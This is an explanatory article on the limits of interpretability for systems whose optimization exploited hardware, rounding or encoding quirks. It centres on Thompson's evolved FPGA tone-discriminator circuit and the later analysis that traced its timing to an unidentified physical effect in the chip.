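# Can interpretability explain systems whose optimization used quirks of hardware, arithmetic or encoding?

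## What interpretability looks for and what a substrate is

Interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained or evolved system produces its behaviour. The system is usually an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's score on some task. Similar automatic searches can also produce electronic circuits and short computer programs. In each case, people write the procedure and the score but not the solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

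When the score depends only on results, the solution often does not use parts that an analyst has names for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network used a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

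The network's equations contained all of that odd method, so someone with the weights and enough patience could have worked it out on paper. Systems are harder to explain when their solutions depend on something the equations leave out, such as a stray electrical property of one chip or the way a computer rounds.

### Representations, steps and the tools for finding them

Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies internal workings, tries to recover a system's representations and the steps that connect them. A *representation* is an internal state that carries information the system uses. Researchers can often train a simple classifier to predict a sentence's length from a network's internal state. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but later parts of the network may not use it.

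Language models commonly have a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token (a word or part of one), the model predicts C because C followed B earlier. Barez and colleagues describe how this works in a two-layer model, using two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The previous-token head records at every position which token came just before, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the second B, the induction head gives most weight to the position with that mark and raises the score of C.

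*Ablation* tests such an account by removing a part, or fixing it at a constant value, to see whether behaviour changes. (People who analysed evolved chips called this clamping.) Ablating the previous-token head should stop the model from predicting C. *Patching* copies an internal state from one run into another. The analyst runs the model on A D C A B, takes the state at the position of C, which now carries the mark "preceded by D", and inserts it into the original run. If the account is right, the induction head finds no match and the score of C falls. The measured effect of a part S is a simple difference:

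effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is some number computed from the output, such as the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. When the inserted value is zero or an average, patching amounts to ablation.

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary. To test whether a set of parts is sufficient, the analyst leaves the set alone, patches everything outside it with states from a run on altered input, and checks whether the behaviour survives. The mechanisms researchers identify typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues. Redundancy is one reason these tests can mislead. If a second pathway takes over when an ablation silences the first, the ablated part appears to do nothing.

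These tests require the system to be divided into parts already. Sharkey and colleagues split reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the system, describing what each component does, and validating the descriptions. They find that the first step is already difficult, because the obvious component of a network, the single neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things.

Many researchers therefore train a *replacement network*, a more readable network that imitates part of the model. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers h that a layer produces and rewrites it as

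h ≈ D z

where D is a large dictionary of patterns and z says how much of each pattern to add. Training pushes nearly all the entries of z to zero, so that only a few patterns account for any one state, and the analyst tries to name each pattern from the inputs that switch it on. A transcoder does the same for a step: it reads a block's input and predicts the block's output through a short list of active patterns.

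The replacements don't imitate the original network perfectly. In one 18-layer model, a version running entirely on replacements agreed with the original's top prediction only about half the time. When studying a single prompt, analysts can add the difference back as a correction so that the two networks match exactly, but they have no description of what the correction does. If part of a solution relied on a quirk of the arithmetic, it could be in that correction without anyone noticing.

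### Substrate and design description

A *substrate* is what a computation runs on or is written in. It can be the physical chip, the number format and order of operations, or the encoding of the data. A *design description* is the idealized account an analyst starts from, such as a logic diagram or a network's equations over exact real numbers. Encoding is the easiest kind of substrate to overlook. A photograph typically reaches a network as a grid of whole numbers, and the network can use patterns in those numbers that no viewer would see in the picture.

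Logic gates show how engineers make a substrate match a design description. A four-line table describes an AND gate, whose output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The physical device handles voltages, which vary continuously. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) begin with what goes wrong if engineers compute with raw voltages. Suppose one block copies its input voltage and another inverts it. Any real copying block adds a small error. The resulting voltage is also a valid signal for a slightly different input, so the next block cannot correct it, and errors accumulate along the chain.

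To solve this, designers use only part of what the device can do. They pick two threshold voltages. Anything at or below the lower one counts as 0, and anything at or above the upper one counts as 1. The range between them is a forbidden zone, where the gate's behaviour is not guaranteed. Outputs must meet tighter limits than inputs, so that a little noise on a wire does no harm. Each gate has a stated propagation delay, an upper limit on the time its output takes to settle once its inputs have settled. In the simplest class of circuits, the wiring must also contain no loops. When a design needs loops, as memory does, engineers usually add a clock, a regular signal that holds results back until the components are steady.

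Within these limits the table is reliable, and a designer can predict how a large assembly of gates will behave from their tables alone. Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *Circuits and Electronics*, tell students that digital designers do not have to care what is inside a gate.

An optimizer will keep to the same limits only if someone builds them into the search. Thompson argued for leaving them out in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995). He discussed the field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic blocks and wiring a computer can rearrange by writing bits into a memory. He pointed out that evolution could use glitches (very short false pulses) and crosstalk (interference between neighbouring wires), which designers avoid, as well as delays inside the chip that nobody can observe from outside. It could even use a manufacturing defect if the faulty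 part happened to help. A clocked circuit moves through a finite list of states, but the state of an unclocked circuit includes the exact timing of its signals, which a logic diagram does not show.

In the same paper, Thompson acknowledged that because no two chips are the same, a circuit evolved on one may fail on another of the same model. The loss of understanding may be a greater drawback. Sekanina (2005) held that evolution can meet a specification while people generally do not know how or why the resulting system computes, and concluded that evolved systems do not qualify as computing mechanisms. That conclusion is stronger than it needs to be, since not knowing a mechanism is no evidence that none exists, but Sekanina does distinguish meeting a specification from having an explanation.

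### Floating point

For software the design description is usually a set of equations over the real numbers, most of which a computer cannot store. It stores approximations in *floating point*, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

Binary digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. So 6.5 is 1.101 × 2², because 1 + 1/2 + 1/8 is 1.625, and four times that is 6.5. The leading 1 is the same for every ordinary number, so the format does not store it.

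A floating-point format has a fixed number of fraction bits, so the numbers it can hold form a grid whose spacing grows with their size. With k fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−k) apart, so the gap doubles at every power of two. Three formats matter most for neural networks. Their parameters below come from *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023), and the gaps follow from the rule above.

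| Format | Stored fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap just above 256 | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 23 | about 0.0000001 | about 0.00003 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Half precision | 10 | about 0.001 | 0.25 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 7 | about 0.008 | 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The last format, bfloat16, has the range of single precision but much coarser steps between values. Engineers introduced it after experiments at Google suggested that training networks is more sensitive to range than to precision.

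The sum or product of two numbers on the grid usually falls off it, so the machine must round. The main standard for floating point, IEEE-754, requires basic operations to return the exact result, rounded to the format. Below the smallest normal number, the format can drop the leading 1 and continue with evenly spaced *subnormal* numbers, down to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in half precision. A result well below that becomes zero, which is called *underflow*. For example, 0.0001 × 0.0001 gives 0 in half precision, but bfloat16 gives a value close to the correct 0.00000001. Some hardware omits subnormal numbers and turns everything below the smallest normal number into zero.

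Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a machine adds 256, 1 and 1 in bfloat16 and rounds after each step. bfloat16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so 256 + 1 is a tie, which the usual rule rounds to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the machine adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and then 258. Half precision can represent 257, so both orders give 258.

Longer sums can have more possible totals, depending on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, takes eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffles them 10,000 times, and gets 102 different totals. Running a neural network consists largely of computing long sums, and the software may add the terms in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling at once.

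The equations and weights are therefore not enough to determine what a machine will output. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, label a model's behaviour with both its weights and the program that runs it. The *deployed network* is the network as a particular machine computes it, as opposed to its equations over real numbers. The machine's arithmetic may also need investigation. Boldo and colleagues complain that makers of machine-learning processors often fail to document it clearly, so researchers have to infer the rules from specially constructed calculations.

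### Search by score and search by gradient

Take the function

g(x) = (x + 256) − 256

In exact arithmetic, g(x) equals x. In bfloat16, with rounding after each operation, g(x) is 0 for every x from 0 to 1, 2 for x between 1 and 3, and 4 for x from 3 to 5, so its graph is a staircase instead of a straight line. These steps can be useful because a network needs nonlinearity to make a decision. How likely an optimizer is to use them depends on where it gets its information.

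A *genetic algorithm* keeps the best-scoring candidates, recombines them, makes random changes and scores the results. In the 1995 paper, Thompson applied one to 100 simulated logic gates with delays of one to five billionths of a second. The target was a steady output of 1,000 cycles per second, a thousand times slower than any ordinary chain of such gates would suggest. The score was the reciprocal of the average timing error at the output, and it took no account of the gates or how they should work together.

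*Evolution strategies* apply the same principle to a list of weights θ. The method makes n copies, adds random noise ε to each, scores them all with a function F, and shifts the weights towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) · Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here σ sets the size of the noise and α sets the size of the step. The search uses only the scores, so anything that affects a score, including the stairs in g, can influence the search.

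How much of the substrate a search can use depends on where it scores candidates. *Intrinsic evolution* measures every candidate on real hardware. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved this way to tell two tones apart. A search that scores candidates in simulation can use only the effects the simulator reproduces and any quirks of the simulator itself.

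Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, differentiates the equations. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give its basic update as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where L measures error, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the step size. Applied to g, the rules of calculus give a slope of 1 everywhere. The real staircase is flat on each step and has no slope at the jumps. Gradient descent thus receives no guidance on how to exploit the stairs, which makes a solution built on rounding less likely, though it does not rule one out. The machine computes the error and the derivatives from values it has already rounded. Reinforcement learning for language models loosens the connection further. As Wu and Xu explain, developers often generate a model's answers with one program and compute gradients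 with another, so the rewards attach to answers that the first program's rounding helped to produce.

### Three ways an explanation can fail

The simplest failure is an *unmeasured variable*, a quantity that affects the behaviour but that nobody records. On a chip, it might be the temperature or a delay inside one component. Ablation can show that a part matters without showing how it affects the behaviour. Neural networks look safer because researchers can record every weight and every internal value, and Simon and colleagues argue that nothing about the learning process is therefore hidden. This is right for the stored numbers, but behaviour can also depend on the order in which the machine added them and how many other requests it was serving. Researchers can log both of these variables, but they have to think to do it.

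A second failure is a *misnamed operation*, one that does not do what its name implies. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 gives 256, but an analyst with a perfect record of the calculation may still expect a larger number. To find the error, the analyst has to compare the equation's prediction with the machine's result or run a *transfer test*. A transfer test means running the same configuration on another substrate, such as a second chip, another precision or another order of operations, to see whether the behaviour survives. Some networks whose equations are linear get their whole ability from rounding, and they would fail this test. A circuit that depends on an unmeasured property of its chip would also fail, so a failed test shows that the behaviour depends on the substrate but does not identify the dependence.

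An explanation can also be a *description at the wrong level*, where the records are complete and the operations are correctly named, but nobody can follow how the behaviour comes about. A table of every neuron's responses may be accurate but of little use if the network's representations are patterns spread over many neurons. A list of all the weights and rounding rules is enough to reproduce every output, but a person who reads it will learn almost nothing. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding requires more than reproducing outputs; it means being able to use knowledge of the mechanism to predict behaviour or reach some other practical goal. There may be no existing words for the right level, since Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently reuse units of information that have no natural human description. Transfer tests do not detect this failure. Even if the network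 that learned modular addition gave the same answers on every computer, an analyst looking for carried digits would find none.

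## A circuit evolved on a chip to tell two tones apart

In 1996 Thompson reported the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array. The circuit receives one of two tones as an electrical signal and outputs a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. He did not know how it worked. In 1999 he and Paul Layzell published an analysis that explains most of the mechanism and traces the rest to a physical effect in the chip that they could not identify.

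### The chip and the task

The chip was a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 rows of 64 identical cells. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner and set the remaining cells to constant values. Each cell contains a function unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, or act as a multiplexer, a switch in which one input selects which of two others appears at the output. A cell takes its inputs from its neighbours to the north, east, west and south. On each side it sends out either its own result or a signal that arrived from another side, so it can pass a neighbour's signal through while computing something unrelated.

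Eighteen bits of memory configure each cell, and 1,800 bits configure the whole corner, which allows about 10⁵⁴² different circuits. None of them can damage the chip, because its internal connections run in only one direction and two outputs can never be connected to each other. The search could therefore load and test any string of 1,800 bits.

The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between low and high. The wave repeats every millisecond at 1 kHz and every tenth of a millisecond at 10 kHz. The output was supposed to go to 5 volts as soon as one tone was present and to 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, because a circuit could count the clock ticks in each cycle and would count ten times as many for the slower tone. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also work, because together they charge at a known rate.

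Thompson provided neither. The only timing reference left was the behaviour of the cells. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so even a path through all 100 cells would delay it by no more than half a microsecond, while the circuit had to distinguish periods of 100 and 1,000 microseconds. Evolution might in principle have produced a clock, a ring of cells with a signal running round it. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), an article in the magazine New Scientist, reports that Thompson thought this unlikely because it would need far more than 100 cells. Many people expected the experiment to fail.

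### How the circuit evolved

The genetic algorithm started from 50 random strings of bits. In every generation, the computer loaded each string into the chip and scored the resulting circuit. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the fittest string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. With probability 0.7, the algorithm cut two parents' strings at the same point and joined the pieces. It then flipped an average of 2.7 of each offspring's 1,800 bits.

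To score a circuit, the equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order and without gaps. An integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, produced one reading i for each burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs between the tones. One that merely copies its input is high half the time for both tones, so it should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. With the constants k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, copying earned a small score, and the search got stuck on circuits that did this. Thompson adjusted the constants to slightly different values, 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973, so that copying scored zero.

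Measuring the average output voltage also let the search reward small improvements. A circuit that averages 2.6 volts for one tone and 2.5 for the other is useless, but it scores better than one that averages 2.5 for both. Thompson's earlier experiments, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, failed.

He kept an oscilloscope, which draws voltage against time, connected to the output throughout. The best circuit of each generation behaved as follows.

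| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 volts | steady 5 volts |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional low pulses | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost perfectly high | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with odd waveforms | mostly low, with odd waveforms |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
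| 4,100 | steady low | steady high |

The high and low outputs swapped between generations 1,400 and 2,800. This didn't lower the score, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference. The run continued to generation 5,000 with no further visible change, and Thompson took the best circuit from that generation as the final circuit. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, of which 250,000 measurements at five seconds each account for about two.

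At generation 220, the high part of the copied wave carried a ripple faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1. By generation 2,550, the output would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its output normally goes to one extreme or the other, but Thompson's search did not enforce the design rules that keep it there. He concluded that the chip was operating as a continuous system, in which exact voltages and exact timing both mattered, and that its gates were not performing logic operations. The later analysis showed that this was true for only part of each cycle.

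The final circuit also handled tones that were not used during its evolution. The output stayed high for any frequency above about 4.5 kHz and low for any below about 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, it switched back and forth between high and low, spending more time low as the frequency fell.

Davidson wrote that the circuit used less than a tenth of the components a human designer would need. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim a significant saving in silicon area, but allowed that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. His explanation for the saving also explains why the circuit is hard to understand. To design it on paper, a person would need equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts they can understand one at a time and restricting how those parts affect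 each other. An analyst depends on the same restrictions, because without them a wiring diagram may not show every way one cell influences another.

### Which cells matter

Thompson first analyzed the circuit using only its configuration. He traced every path through wires and function units that led to the output, and deleted everything else. About half of the circuit remained. He kept a cell's inputs even where its logical function ignored them, because nobody knew how these cells really behaved when connected in unclocked loops.

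He then used ablation to look for cells that did nothing. To clamp a cell, he connected its function output to a one-bit memory inside the cell, which the computer could set to 0 or 1 and lock. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and measured the circuit's score. It released the cell if the score fell and otherwise left it clamped, then picked another. Because the clamps accumulated, the program would not count two cells as useless if the circuit needed at least one of them.

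The program's measurements were longer than those used during evolution, but they still couldn't detect the small drop in score from clamping any one of certain cells in the top-left corner. The loss was obvious once the program had clamped all of them. Thompson settled these cases by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a new clamp had caused an occasional stray spike.

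When he finished, 32 cells were left. Thompson suggested that the small number might be a side effect of the search. Genetic algorithms of this kind tend to drift towards configurations that most mutations do not harm, and a circuit that needs fewer cells has fewer bits that a mutation can damage.

Clamping several cells affected the output even though tracing had found no path from them to it. Thompson shaded these cells grey on his diagram. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, either adding stray pulses to the output or making it slightly slower to change when the tone changed. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right badly damaged the circuit's performance, although none of its neighbours used its result. Two working connections passed across that cell on their way elsewhere.

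The grey cells had to be acting through something other than the ordinary wires between cells. Thompson thought they probably interacted very locally with neighbouring components. He suggested the shared power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as possible routes, but tested neither. The clamping search had shown only that the diagram was missing at least one kind of influence.

By the following year he had a guess about how the whole circuit worked. He told Davidson that its many feedback loops probably produced delayed and altered versions of the input, which interfered with the original in a way that depended on the frequency. "But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works," he added. Part of the difficulty was that the chip let him read its internal points only as 0 or 1, so he could not see the voltages in between. Layzell was building a circuit board on which they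 could measure every component with analogue instruments.

### A logic diagram for an illogical circuit

Thompson and Layzell began their 1999 analysis by asking what an explanation of such a circuit could look like. Engineers usually explain a machine by dividing it into parts and giving each part a job. This works because people design machines that way, but an evolved circuit may not divide so neatly. Instead of asking in general how the circuit works, Thompson and Layzell therefore asked narrower questions that an engineer would need answered, above all whether it would keep working. Each test during evolution had lasted only seconds, and some simple systems run normally for much longer before their behaviour changes abruptly with no outside cause. A short test would not reveal this.

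They listed eight tactics. An analyst can:

- probe the circuit inside, or run it under abnormal conditions such as odd inputs or a changed supply voltage
- apply mathematics, at least to the parts that allow it
- simulate the circuit
- rebuild it from other components
- monitor how much power it draws, which on this type of chip rises with internal activity
- pick up its radio emissions with a tuned receiver
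- study its evolutionary ancestors, in which a mechanism may be plainer than it is after thousands of generations of refinement
- compare it with slightly different circuits from the same population.

An analyst learns little from watching only the normal inputs and outputs, because any circuit that meets the specification will look much the same from outside. To observe an internal signal, the analyst must route an extra connection to one of the chip's pins, and that connection can disturb the circuit or stop it working.

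Thompson and Layzell began to understand this circuit by giving it an abnormal input, one whose frequency rose slowly from 1 to 10 kHz. As the frequency rose, the output spent more and more of its time high, but it switched rapidly between low and high rather than drifting through intermediate voltages. This suggested that digital terms might fit at least part of the circuit, so they provisionally assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the configuration as a logic diagram.

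The diagram fell into three parts, labelled A, B and C. Parts A and B contain unclocked loops, in which a gate's output eventually returns to its own input, so the analysts could not rely on the diagram to predict their behaviour. But many of the gates were helpful because a single input can fix their output. An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1. Such functions are called *canalyzing*.

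A single gate can show how this stops a loop. A NOR gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. Suppose its output returns to one input after a delay of 5 nanoseconds, and the other input is a control. While the control is 0, the gate keeps inverting its own earlier output, so it oscillates with a period of 10 nanoseconds. Setting the control to 1 holds the output at 0, which stops the oscillation even though the loop's wire is intact.

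The tone itself controls the loops in parts A and B of the evolved circuit. Whenever the input goes high, a cascade of canalyzing gates breaks every loop. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in both parts settle at fixed values and stay there until the input goes low.

Part C is built around a multiplexer. While B is in its fixed state, the multiplexer selects its own output, fed back through an even number of inversions and a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. The inversions cancel out, so the loop can hold either a 1 or a 0. A brief disturbance could circulate for a while, but a constant value is the most stable condition. The whole circuit's output comes from this loop.

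### The silent pulse

The circuit's output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit also responded correctly to single pulses, although evolution had tested it only on continuous tones. After one short pulse of high voltage, like those in the 10 kHz tone, the output went high and stayed high through further short pulses. One long pulse, like those in the 1 kHz tone, made it go low again. The circuit was measuring how long the input stayed high. The time it stayed low did not matter, and 200 nanoseconds of low voltage on either side of a pulse were enough for a correct response.

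The pulse, which is the high half of each cycle, lasts 500 microseconds in the slow tone and 50 microseconds in the fast one. The output reached the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of either pulse. Yet A and B had been fixed since the first 20 nanoseconds of the pulse and, judging by the output, C was constant too.

No logic diagram can account for this. In a network of gates, the next state depends on the present value of every gate, any signals still travelling between them, and the input. Fifty microseconds into a pulse, all the gates have settled and no signals are travelling. At 500 microseconds this is still true, and A and B hold the same values as before. Part C may hold a 0 or a 1, but that value records the circuit's last decision and carries no information about the current pulse. The diagram therefore predicts the same response whether the input falls at 50 or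 500 microseconds. The real circuit responds differently, so some physical quantity that the diagram omits must differ between the two times. This is an unusually clear example of the *unmeasured variable*, because the analysts could prove that it existed without knowing what it was.

This explanation holds only if the circuit really was inactive during the pulse. Some faint activity might instead have continued throughout the pulse and kept time, so Thompson and Layzell looked for it in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but for each loop they observed at least one signal while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and they never saw activity during a pulse.

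The remaining possibility was very short glitches, which might circulate inside the chip but die out on the way to the pin. Around a loop with a 9-nanosecond delay, such a glitch would have to survive more than 5,000 trips during the short pulse and more than 55,000 during the long one. Thompson and Layzell built a glitch-catcher from two of the chip's own cells, which acted as a one-bit memory that a passing glitch would flip. It detected nothing on any of the loops, though a glitch strong enough to circulate for tens of microseconds should have triggered it. These observations also rule out Thompson's guess from 1997, because delayed copies of the signal cannot interfere during the pulse if no signals are moving.

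The two analysts then ran two experiments that in effect tested whether the circuit's behaviour would transfer off the chip. First, they simulated the circuit in PSPICE, a standard program for modelling electronics, and tried many combinations of delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit never told the tones apart, although it did settle within a few tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, as the logic diagram and the measurements on the chip had indicated. They also built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, because the XC6216 makes its gates out of multiplexers, and imitated the relative delays. That version also failed to tell the tones apart, and despite their efforts it never showed any activity during a pulse.

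A failed copy is weaker evidence than a successful one, because one of its delays may have been wrong. But these failures are consistent with the argument from the logic diagram. Both copies reproduced the original's wiring and approximate timing and settled as it did, but neither could measure a pulse.

### What an ancestor revealed

Thompson and Layzell went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. Its output was low during a pulse, then settled into a stable, long-lasting oscillation. It could oscillate at two rates, and the length of the pulse determined which. This ancestor was useless as a tone detector because it never produced a steady answer, but it already performed the crucial step of converting the length of a pulse into the frequency of an oscillation.

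The circuit's immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower of the two rates, whatever the pulse. The two configurations had identical logic diagrams, so comparing the diagrams could not reveal the change that created the ability. The mutations had altered things such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored.

Although an ignored input does nothing on the diagram, selecting a different source for it on the chip switches different transistors and connects different pieces of metal. In this case, the ability to measure time appeared along with that change. Thompson had been right to keep ignored inputs when he traced connections in 1996. The comparison was also further evidence against circulating glitches, because the mutations had not changed how the loops were implemented.

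With the ancestor as a guide, the analysts found similar two-way oscillations at points inside Part A of the final circuit. They could now follow the mechanism from the end of a pulse to the output:

1. While the input is high, A and B are fixed, and C holds the previous answer.
2. When the input falls, the loops in A are released and begin to oscillate. How they oscillate depends on some initial condition, which the length of the pulse has set.
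3. During the first 100 nanoseconds or so, B and C respond differently to the two kinds of oscillation. C has a brief transient of its own, which interacts with the signals from A and B.
4. Within 200 nanoseconds, the loop in C either returns to its old value or flips to the new one. It then keeps the output steady while the rest of the circuit goes on oscillating.

They successfully simulated how B and C work. The simulation produced the right behaviour from the stated parts and delays, without the chip, so their account of those parts, at least, has passed a demanding test. Their claim about A has less support. The oscillations exist and depend on the pulse, but no simulation produced that dependence.

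The model also explained most of the puzzle of the grey cells. The delays on the connections from A to B and C are critical because the decision depends on signals meeting at the right moment. Every grey cell is right beside one of these connections or part of its path. Varying the delays in the simulation had effects similar to interfering with the grey cells on the chip, so the grey cells appear to fine-tune the delays. It is still unclear how a clamped cell changes the delay of a signal next to it, and either of Thompson's original suggestions could play a role.

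### The magnetic legend

Popular accounts tend to treat the grey cells as the whole mystery. Davidson reported that 32 cells were essential, that five more had no logical purpose, and that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected those five. He presented the cause as uncertain, possibly capacitance or electromagnetic inductance. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives a total of 37 working cells. It says that the chip lost its ability when Thompson disabled any one of the five, and that magnetic flux was the most likely link between them and the main circuit. Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) states without qualification that the chip "relies on magnetic flux and quantum weirdness".

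Thompson's paper gives the size of the working circuit as 32 cells and does not add the grey cells to that number. It reports severe damage from clamping only one of them. It mentions electromagnetic coupling as one of two untested possibilities and does not mention quantum effects. Neither this paper nor the 1999 analysis demonstrated magnetic coupling.

The larger error in these popular accounts is about which part of the circuit's behaviour was unexplained. The grey cells adjust delays in a part of the mechanism that the analysts understood well enough to simulate. The analysts could not explain how Part A comes to start differently after a long pulse, and none of these accounts mentions that. The *Damn Interesting* article appeared eight years after the analysis but gives the impression that nobody had any idea how the circuit worked.

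### Can anyone rely on it?

Thompson and Layzell wanted to know whether the circuit might fail after running for a long time. The logic diagram shows that every time the input goes high, all the loops in A and B break and their gates return to the same fixed values. This happens 1,000 times a second for the slow tone and 10,000 times for the fast one, so an irregularity in the oscillations can't build up over hours or days. Thompson and Layzell therefore judged this kind of long-term failure very unlikely.

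Their argument concerns the circuit's logical state and does not directly cover the unknown quantity in Part A, which must escape the reset to record the length of the pulse. Indirect evidence suggests that this quantity does not accumulate either. The circuit judged a pulse correctly after as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input, so very little of the previous measurement can have remained. The reset does not protect against slow changes to the chip, such as ageing.

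The analysts could therefore use an incomplete explanation to rule out a class of failures. They knew when the loops were broken, even though they did not know what kept the time.

### The effect nobody identified

The initial state of Part A depends on something that changes while the circuit is electrically quiet. Thompson and Layzell ruled out ordinary circuit activity, including glitches, as the explanation. They also ruled out beats, the slow pulsations that arise when two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency combine. Beats would naturally explain how gates that switch in nanoseconds could produce a period of microseconds, but they need oscillations, and there were none during the pulse. The other explanations they excluded were metastability, in which a memory element hovers between 0 and 1 before settling on one of them, and the gradual warming of the chip by its own operation.

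They were left with a guess: some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. Any two pieces of metal close together on a chip can store a little charge, whether or not a designer wanted them to. If such a capacitance charges through a high resistance, the fraction of its final voltage that it reaches after a time t is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ, the time constant, is the product of the resistance and the capacitance. With τ at 100 microseconds, the voltage reaches 39 per cent of its final value in the short pulse and 99 per cent in the long one, which leaves plenty of difference for the loops in A to amplify. With τ at 1 microsecond, it is full in both cases and carries no information. With τ at a tenth of a second it has barely started in either.

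The circuit's response to other frequencies fits a time constant in the middle of this range. Its output stayed high above 4.5 kHz, where the high half of the wave lasts less than about 110 microseconds, and low below 1.6 kHz, where it lasts more than about 310 microseconds. The threshold between short and long pulses therefore lies between these two durations. Whatever stores the pulse length must still be changing noticeably after 100 microseconds, some 20,000 times the delay of a single cell, and must reset within about 200 nanoseconds once the input falls. A capacitance could do both if the oscillating loops discharged it much faster than the quiet circuit charged it, but nobody has measured one doing so.

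The physical effect behind the circuit's timing would be difficult to find, because it is a property of this chip's construction and attaching a probe at the right point would add capacitance. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) offers an open-source platform for new experiments of this type, but a circuit evolved on a different chip might not keep time in the same way. The dividing line between tones in Thompson's circuit also shifted with temperature, and the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model. Both would be expected if the timing depends on a physical property of the silicon, but several such properties vary with temperature and from chip to chip, so these results don't identify which one is responsible.

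## Moving evolved circuits to other chips and temperatures

Thompson's tone circuit evolved entirely on one chip and kept time by a physical effect that nobody identified. Running the circuit on other chips can measure how much it depends on the original. Scoring every candidate on several chips and at several temperatures during evolution might prevent this dependence. A circuit that didn't rely on stray physical effects might then be understandable from its logic diagram. Researchers have often tested whether evolved circuits are portable, but they have seldom studied whether the portable ones are easier to explain.

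### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson tested it outside the range by heating the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. On the hot chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone should have stayed high but kept dropping briefly to 0 volts. On the cold chip, the output for the 1 kHz tone should have stayed low but kept jumping briefly to 5 volts. The dividing line between the tones moved to higher frequencies as the chip warmed, whereas an ordinary digital circuit behaves identically across its rated temperatures and fails abruptly outside them.

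The unidentified effect could be a stray capacitance that charges or drains through leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor when it is off. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit the size of the shift. At 31.2 °C the output stayed high for every frequency above 4.5 kHz. When the chip was twelve degrees warmer, the output did not quite stay high even at 10.4 kHz, the exact frequency of the faster test tone, so the limit had more than doubled. Leakage roughly doubles with every 10 degrees, whereas logic gates change speed by only a few per cent over such a range.

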